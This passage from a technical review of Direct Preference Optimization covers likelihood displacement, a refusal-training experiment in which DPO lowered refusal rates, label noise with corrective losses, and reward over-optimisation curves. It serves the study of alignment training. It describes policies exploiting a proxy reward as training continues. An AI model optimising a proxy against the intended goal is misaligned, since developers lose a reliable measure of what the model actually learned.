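where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Subtracting one from the other gives $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step widens the margin as intended. But each response's change also depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

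Suppose $g_w$ has length 2 and $g_l$ has length 3. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the chosen log-probability rises by $C$ and the rejected one falls by $6C$. If the cosine is 0.8, both fall, the chosen one by $0.8C$ and the rejected one by $4.2C$. In general, the chosen response loses probability when the cosine exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. If $g_w$ is the longer gradient, both responses can rise instead, which is a problem for a developer who wants to stop a model giving dangerous answers. On the same summarisation data, Yuan and colleagues saw both log-probabilities rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama 3 8B.

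They found that the gradient for the rejected response was often the larger one. This may be because, under softmax, a token's gradient is near zero when its probability is near 1 and much larger when the token is unlikely. The rejected response's gradient therefore tends to grow as training makes that response less likely, which makes it easier to meet the condition for both responses' probabilities to fall together.

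Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar progression. Their three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They derive the imbalance by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

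Training changes weights rather than probabilities, so the lengths and directions of $g_w$ and $g_l$ are a better guide to what happens than the loss's sensitivity to each probability, which overstates the problem. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.0001, the loss is a thousand times more sensitive to the rejected probability, but its derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size.

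Yan and colleagues show where the probability goes in a toy model, a small network that maps four prompts to ten responses. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the data. When the chosen and rejected responses all started at a probability of 0.12, the chosen ones first gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen ones declined too, and the two unseen responses gained the lost probability. Yan and colleagues then varied the starting probability, using 0.12 to imitate on-policy responses and 0.02 for off-policy ones. When both chosen and rejected responses were on-policy, the damage was mild and the best response peaked at about 0.6.

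"Dispersion" suggests that the lost probability spreads out, whereas "squeezing" means that it concentrates. A toy example with only two unseen responses can't show which happens. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the model's most likely tokens became more likely, which suggests concentration, at least in small models trained on off-policy data.

### Similar responses and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement for cases in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

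The probability of the preferred response can fall even when the responses are short and the dataset is small. One experiment trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with chosen and rejected responses of one token each. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer, had risen by 0.40 on average. This reversal was temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no". In Llama 3 8B, training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to other spellings of "yes".

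Why should "Yes" gain when neither label mentions it? A token's logit is the dot product of its own vector $W_z$ with the hidden embedding $h$, the network's numerical summary of the text so far. Training on the pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so each token's logit changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two responses have in common. In an invented example, the first coordinate of each vector stands for meaning and the second for tone. "No" is (2, 0.5), "Never" is (2, −0.5) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), which has no meaning component. Moving $h$ by ten units in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 5 and that of "Yes" by 10. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", it ends with about 0.05 for "No" and about 0.95 for "Yes".

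Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which pushes the chosen response up. Displacement happens when the movement of $h$ outweighs this.

For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues adds dot products between the hidden embeddings along the two responses. Each has a coefficient, and over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked. Setting them all to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

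$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden embedding just before token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h_{l,k'}$ is the one just before token $k'$ of the rejected response. The score is higher when the model represents the two responses more similarly, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

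The researchers tested this by ranking the pairs in a dataset by score and training separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict displacement.

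The raw score has a length bias, because nearly all the dot products are positive and a longer rejected response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that replaces each sum with an average. This version is zero when the two averages are equal.

### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts, and an automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

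After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama, even though the refusal was the preferred response in every pair that had one refusal and one non-refusal. The rate fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a nearly identical one, much as it had with "No" and "Never". Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the quality of the reward model's choices was not the main problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly links displacement to noisy pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous.

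The responses in this experiment were on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model itself. This should reduce squeezing, as it did in Yan and colleagues' toy model, but it evidently does not prevent displacement when the two responses are nearly identical.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. They compared this with adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, and with training on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from various other models.

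| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma 2B | Chosen log-probability, Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised loss |
| DPO with a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked, but 5% of this dataset is only about 18 pairs, so training involved far fewer updates, which may account for part of the benefit. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

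### When a falling chosen response matters

A falling chosen log-probability does not show that training has failed. Models trained on filtered data refused more often than before, even though the chosen responses lost a great deal of probability. Training with the supervised loss raised the probability of the chosen responses but improved refusal less.

There is even an argument that it has to fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it in terms of KL divergence. Suppose developers first run SFT on the chosen responses, and the reference policy learns to produce them exactly as often as they occur in the data. The average change in their log-probability during DPO is then

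$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

which cannot be positive. Any change at all lowers the average. Say the chosen answers to a prompt are A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and the reference policy matches this. If DPO moves the model to 70%, 20% and 10%, the average log-probability falls by 0.09. If A is the best answer, the model has improved.

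In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the chosen responses had lost probability after four epochs of ordinary DPO, yet judges preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 67% and 64% of comparisons (again leaving out degenerate outputs).

This argument assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of chosen responses, but Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped SFT. Even when the assumption holds, the argument doesn't show that a fall of any size is harmless. The average fall then equals the KL divergence, so a large fall means that the model has moved a long way from the reference policy. The argument also doesn't show where the probability went, and neither does the fraction of pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference policy did. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that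 this kind of accuracy counts a pair as a success even if both responses have lost probability.

Displacement is harmless when a prompt has many good answers and the probability moves to some of them, such as paraphrases of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues think this is common in general instruction-following, where DPO often improves results. Displacement may even be desirable when the chosen response is only the better of two mediocre samples, because the model doesn't need to reproduce it.

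The lost probability does severe harm when it goes to wrong, unsafe or repetitive text. In mathematics and programming, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Yuan and colleagues add that displacement is also harmful when the chosen responses come from a stronger model or a human expert and the aim is to reproduce them. In safety training, the danger is greatest when both responses in a pair are acceptable refusals, because lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other and leave compliance as the most likely response.

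## What do wrongly labelled pairs add to the problem?

Likelihood displacement can occur without wrong labels, as the refusal experiment showed. Real preference data also contain many plainly wrong labels, and DPO treats every label as certain.

### How many labels are wrong?

Error rates are hard to measure because preferences rarely have a true answer to check against, so researchers usually measure disagreement instead. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, although presumably some of these were a tie against a preference rather than opposite preferences. The crowdworkers and the experts still ranked the six models in the same order, because errors on individual pairs tend to average out in a ranking, but DPO trains on the individual pairs.

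People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each judgement is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other, two judgements agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is 68% when $\varepsilon$ is 20%. The real error rate may be lower, because some people may have switched to "about the same". Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs that someone had marked "much better".

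Estimates of label noise across whole datasets vary. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put it at 20–40%, whether the annotators are people or language models, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers 5–20% typical. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. A single label per pair doesn't distinguish the two. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for keeping them apart, because clearer instructions can reduce mistakes, but disagreement that comes from people's differing beliefs is information worth recording.

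Removing a few careless annotators would probably not help much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people varied smoothly in how inconsistently they rated the harmfulness of related items, with no separate group of bad annotators. Those were ratings of single items, though, so the finding may not hold for preference pairs.

### Random flips and biased judges

The simplest model of label noise swaps each pair's labels with the same probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. Suppose a share $\eta$ of careful judges would prefer response A to response B. After the flips, the share of labels that favour A is

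$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta).$$

If 80% of judges prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, then $q$ is 68%. Liang and colleagues prove that the preference probability at DPO's optimum shifts in exactly this way. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $\eta$, so random flips weaken the preference for A but do not reverse it.

A biased judge can reverse the preference a model learns on some kinds of pairs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, let the flip rate differ from pair to pair, so the average rate matters less than where the errors fall. For example, a judge that favours long answers may be right almost every time the better answer is longer, and wrong most of the time when the better answer is much shorter. Its overall error rate might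 be only 10%, but $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half on the second group, so a model trained on those labels learns the wrong order there. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not correct this.

Human errors probably cluster too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses they were judging, found no bias towards the first or second response. But annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses, a sign of indecision.

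*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared the two kinds of error at equal rates, using Pythia-2.8B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives DPO's reward accuracy, which is the percentage of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward; random guessing would score 50%.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
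| Flips that depend on length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate noise, did better at 10% but fell to 44.9% when 40% of the flips depended on length. One would expect a score below 50% from a model that has learned the judge's bias instead of the preference.

### Why wrong pairs pull hardest

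DPO gives each pair a gradient weight of $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Suppose the model has learned some preference well, so that correctly labelled pairs of that kind have a margin of 4. A similar pair with its labels swapped then has a margin of −4. The weights are $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$ and $\sigma(4) = 0.982$, so the wrong pair pulls about 55 times as hard as a correct one. (The size of the update also depends on the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so 55 is the ratio of the weights only.)

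Liang and colleagues point out that this is risky because a strongly negative margin may mean either that the model has something to learn or that the label is wrong, and DPO gives the pair more weight in both cases. With clean data, this weighting is useful because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

At a flip rate of 20%, correct pairs outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the two groups balance when each wrong pair pulls on the margin four times as hard as each correct one. This happens at a margin of 1.39, which is also the optimum when 80% of judges agree. Above 1.39, the wrong pairs pull the margin back down.

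### Can wrong labels hold the margin down?

This balance leads to an odd result. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, study how the margin changes during training when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped. With $h$ for the margin without beta, and averaging over correct and flipped labels,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta h) = \beta\,\big[(1-\varepsilon) - \sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

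The margin stops moving when $\sigma(\beta h) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With clean labels there is no such point, and the margin grows without limit. So wrong labels seem to supply the limit that DPO lacks, and the paper describes noise as an implicit regulariser. If runaway margins are part of the problem, should developers add a few wrong labels on purpose?

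The experiments show smaller margins with flipped labels. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 500 mathematics problems, each with a verified correct solution and an incorrect one, and set beta to 0.1. The table compares DPO's final margins with the values from the formula. It also gives the value at which IPO's margin should settle. Flipped labels lower that value from $1/(2\tau)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$ but don't change the speed of convergence.

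| Flip rate | DPO limit from the formula | DPO margin measured | IPO's predicted margin ($\tau = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,041 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 114 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 64 | 3.0 |

The measured margins are about four times the formula's. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane attribute this to pairs sharing the same weights, and adjust for it with an effective beta of $\beta/4.4$, which they fitted to the clean run. This changes the predictions to 130, 97 and 61, close to the measurements. The clean figure is much less certain, because four clean runs with different random seeds had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, and the lowest of these is not far above the result with 5% flips. With 10% flips, the margin also fell on other data, from 465 to 44 on a larger set of mathematics problems, from 257 to 41 on school mathematics and from 160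 to 46 on programming.

IPO's margin stayed small with or without flipped labels. Its four clean runs ended between 4.9 and 7.1, near the target of 5. On the other three datasets, 10% flips gave margins of 1.4, 7.1 and 0.3, whereas the formula predicts 4.

Wrong labels may not protect the model in practice, because the proof treats every pair as if it came with both labels, in the proportions $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. That is a fair description when the dataset contains many similar pairs with contradictory labels and the model cannot tell the correct labels from the flipped ones. In most datasets, though, each pair appears with only one label, and a large model can memorise the label for that particular pair.

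Suppose ten pairs each contrast a concise answer with a wordy one, and the labels favour the concise answer in eight pairs and the wordy answer in two. If the model learns only a general preference for concision, the best it can do is a margin of 1.39 and an average loss of 0.50. If it also learns to recognise the two odd pairs by some accidental detail, such as a name in the prompt, it can push the other eight margins towards plus infinity and these two towards minus infinity, and the loss approaches zero. No finite margin is then optimal, so the model can always lower the loss by memorising further.

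The model in the margin study apparently had not memorised the flipped pairs as firmly as the others. If it had, 5% flips would have lowered the average margin in the true direction by only about a tenth, but the measured margin fell by almost nine tenths. A model trained for longer on more data may memorise them. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries with some labels flipped, and the gap between DPO's losses on flipped and correct training pairs narrowed during training, as it would if the model were memorising the flipped pairs. With 20% flips, the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three. Without added flips, it rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two.

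Even where the limit holds, it applies only to the margin. With a flip rate of 20% and a beta of 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities at the balance point has grown by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million, but both responses can still become unlikely together, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example with two contradictory labels. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane acknowledge that, because of displacement, the margin may not track the chosen response's probability. Their paper uses "collapse" to mean a fall in margins, which does not show whether the text has broken down.

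### Losses that correct for flips

Developers who know or can estimate the flip rate can build it into the loss. The ordinary DPO loss on a pair is $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$, and the loss with the labels swapped is $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels by giving each swapped label a little weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w).$$

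Every pair now has, in effect, both labels. The loss for each pair is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and memorising the pair cannot move that point. (The same value of $\varepsilon$ applies to every pair, unlike soft labels built from each pair's reward gap.)

Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the swapped loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

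Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, describe its purpose as removing the bias that flips introduce. Call the loss under the true labels $A$ and the loss under the swapped labels $B$. A pair is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,A.$$

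The terms in $B$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the clean loss. When the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is zero, the corrected loss is the ordinary DPO loss. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero, because the labels carry less and less information.

The two corrections, cDPO and rDPO, shift DPO's result in opposite directions. Suppose everyone prefers the same response, but 20% of labels are flipped and the model cannot tell which. DPO settles where it gives the better response an 80% chance of being preferred. cDPO smooths labels that the flips have already smoothed, so it settles at 68%. rDPO moves towards 100%, as DPO would with clean labels, so the margin between the two responses can again grow without limit. On a pair that the model can memorise, rDPO's loss also has no lower bound.

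ROPO does not need to know the flip rate. Liang and colleagues add a term that levels off when the model strongly disagrees with a label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

ROPO sets $\alpha$ to 14. The full method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with new pairs that treat the model's own response as the rejected one. ROPO's loss is better than DPO's at identifying wrongly labelled pairs. In one test on the Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for DPO's loss.

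Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from features such as the lengths of the responses and how likely the model finds them. Their method, FA-DPO, trains this estimator alongside the policy and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

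A pair with an estimated flip rate of one half has no effect, and above one half the update reverses direction.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up a pair's margin, leaving out the common factor of beta. For losses that need a flip rate, it uses 20%.

| Loss | Gradient weight | At $m=-4$ | At $m=0$ | At $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
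| rDPO | $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| ROPO | $\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m))$ | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| FA-DPO | $\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x}\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

cDPO still lets wrong pairs pull hard, and it pushes well-learned correct pairs back as well. rDPO reduces the dominance of wrong pairs from 55 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but it does so by pushing on every pair forever. That constant push resembles the cruder baseline whose model wrote "when" over and over, so rDPO could make collapse more likely in long runs on small datasets. Nobody seems to have tested this. ROPO and FA-DPO concentrate on pairs about which the model is undecided. The price is that they learn slowly from a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

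*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also lowers the weight of suspect pairs and can reverse them. In simulations, the method had a smaller error than rDPO, both with random flips and with flips that depended on the pair's features. When the flips were clear-cut, one setting reversed 27% to 85% of them and discarded at most 0.05% of the correct comparisons.

### Flipping labels on purpose

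Researchers test these losses by flipping a known share of the labels in a dataset, training on the result and comparing the model's answers with a baseline. Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the pair, trained for one epoch and compared each model with the SFT model it started from. The table gives win rates for plain DPO.

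| Data and model | Kind of flip | No added flips | With flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Random | 90.6% | 82.7% at a rate of 40% |
| Reddit summaries, Mistral 7B | Random | 63.0% | 49.6% at a rate of 40% |
| Reddit summaries, Llama 2 7B | Random | 56.8% | 35.2% at a rate of 40% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | Depends on the pair | 67.0% | 60.1% at 10%, 64.4% at 40% |
| HH Golden, Pythia-1B | Depends on the pair | 87.0% | 34.1% at 10%, 26.9% at 40% |

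Both papers cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that a 10% increase in noise could lower win rate by 30%. The table shows that this doesn't hold in general, since at a flip rate of 10% one dataset lost 53 percentage points and another lost 7. Xu, Ye and colleagues suggest that HH Golden is so sensitive because its chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions.

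The corrected losses have a mixed record, and cDPO has the worst. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, cDPO won 76.3% of comparisons without added flips and 58.9% with 40% of pairs flipped, well below plain DPO in both cases. Qu and colleagues compared several methods with DPO by training Llama 2 7B with LoRA for one epoch on data with random flips. GPT-5.1 compared the answers to 800 prompts, and they scored each method as 1 plus its share of wins minus its share of losses, so a score of 1 means the method did as well as DPO.

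| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | Dialogue, 20% flipped | Dialogue, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Their method, with learned weights | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.24 |

IPO and cDPO both set a finite target margin for each pair, and both did worse than plain DPO here, so a limited margin is evidently not enough to make a method robust to noise. The margin study reached a similar result on UltraFeedback without added flips, where cDPO averaged about one point below DPO on an instruction-following test. The last row also shows how hard it can be to find the wrong labels. On summaries with 20% flips, the learned weights averaged 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flips, they averaged 0.52 and 0.50, so the method could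 barely distinguish them.

rDPO did well in that comparison, but its formula assumes random flips. On HH Golden, where the flips depended on the pair, its win rate fell from 82.8% at a flip rate of 10% to 54.1% at 40%. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested it against systematic bias. They trained Llama 2 7B for three epochs on data in which 30% of the labels favoured the longer response. Against the SFT model, DPO won 36.2% of comparisons, cDPO 33.5%, IPO 45.2% and rDPO 57.0%. But rDPO also wrote the longest answers, at 450 tokens on average against 407 for DPO, and the GPT-4 judge may have shared the bias in the training labels. In a second experiment, which swapped labels so that harmful responses won, rDPO's answers were the most harmful of all the methods' at a flip rate of 15%.

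The method that does best in each of these papers is usually the one the paper proposes. With Mistral 7B and 40% of pairs flipped, ROPO won 75.8% of comparisons on summaries, while DPO won 49.6%. But ROPO also beat DPO by 16 points without any added flips, and it filters the training data and adds new pairs as well as changing the loss. On UltraFeedback, ROPO's added term alone scored 1.4 points below DPO without flips and 3.7 points above it with 40% flipped. FA-DPO kept a win rate of 78.6% on HH Golden with 40% flipped, but the flips came from the same kind of logistic rule that FA-DPO fits, which real annotators may not follow.

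### Lower win rates or collapse?

These experiments measure win rates and reward accuracy, and Afzali and colleagues also measure length and harmfulness. None of them reports how many outputs were repetitive, empty or malformed. A model can lose most comparisons and still write fluent answers, so the results show that wrong labels lower quality, but not whether they cause collapse.

The HH Golden result comes closest. With 10% of labels flipped, the DPO model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, yet its answers beat the SFT model's only 34% of the time. cDPO and ROPO ranked pairs with almost the same accuracy, 93.2% and 93.3%, but their answers beat the SFT model's 57% and 81% of the time. Ranking accuracy therefore did not reveal what was wrong with DPO's answers. The cause could be displacement, or a harmless-looking change, such as longer answers, that the judge disliked. The log-probabilities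 of the chosen responses, or a count of broken outputs, would help distinguish the two.

On UltraFeedback, by contrast, accuracy fell much more than win rate. At a flip rate of 40%, DPO's accuracy at ranking the test pairs had dropped from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but the win rate of its answers had dropped only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

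## How soon does over-optimisation appear, and how can it be detected?

In the HH Golden experiment, DPO made the model's answers worse, but ranking accuracy did not show it. Developers therefore need to know when quality starts to fall and which measurements reveal it. Researchers first measured this decline carefully in the older method, which trains a policy against a separate reward model.

### Gold and proxy rewards

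People can't judge outputs at every step of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell.

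They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far, so the KL divergence has by then grown to about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-$n$, the researchers chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

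Larger proxy reward models and more labelled pairs gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Improvement and damage both took far more KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-$n$, so the same KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of each depending on the method. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

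### The same curve without a reward model

In the paper that contains the null-space proof, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They took Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran SFT on Reddit summaries, and then trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. They tested the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, with seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

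For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. In runs with a small beta, which are only loosely constrained, most models did best in the first quarter of the epoch. At 128 pairs per step, that quarter is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the peak could lie somewhat earlier or later. A win rate from 256 prompts also has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single measurement.

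Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as Gao's formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't specifically favour a logarithmic form.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly matters, probably because they held the reward model fixed while they changed the policy. In DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models helped in the earlier experiments.

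Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Later work confirms that quality often falls while training continues, but the timing varies a great deal:

- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on summaries with three random seeds. At a beta of 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data. One reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so a mismatch between annotators and judge can't explain the decline.
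- Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The runs with the widest gaps between chosen and rejected responses got worse after about 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO, roughly half an epoch.
- Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used LoRA on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On every model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped.

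These studies differ in model, data, learning rate, beta and the use of LoRA, so they don't show which difference delayed the peak, but they do show that no single number of epochs is safe in every case. The best checkpoint may come before or after the end of the first epoch, so a developer who tests only then may miss it or stop training too soon.

### Two recent failures

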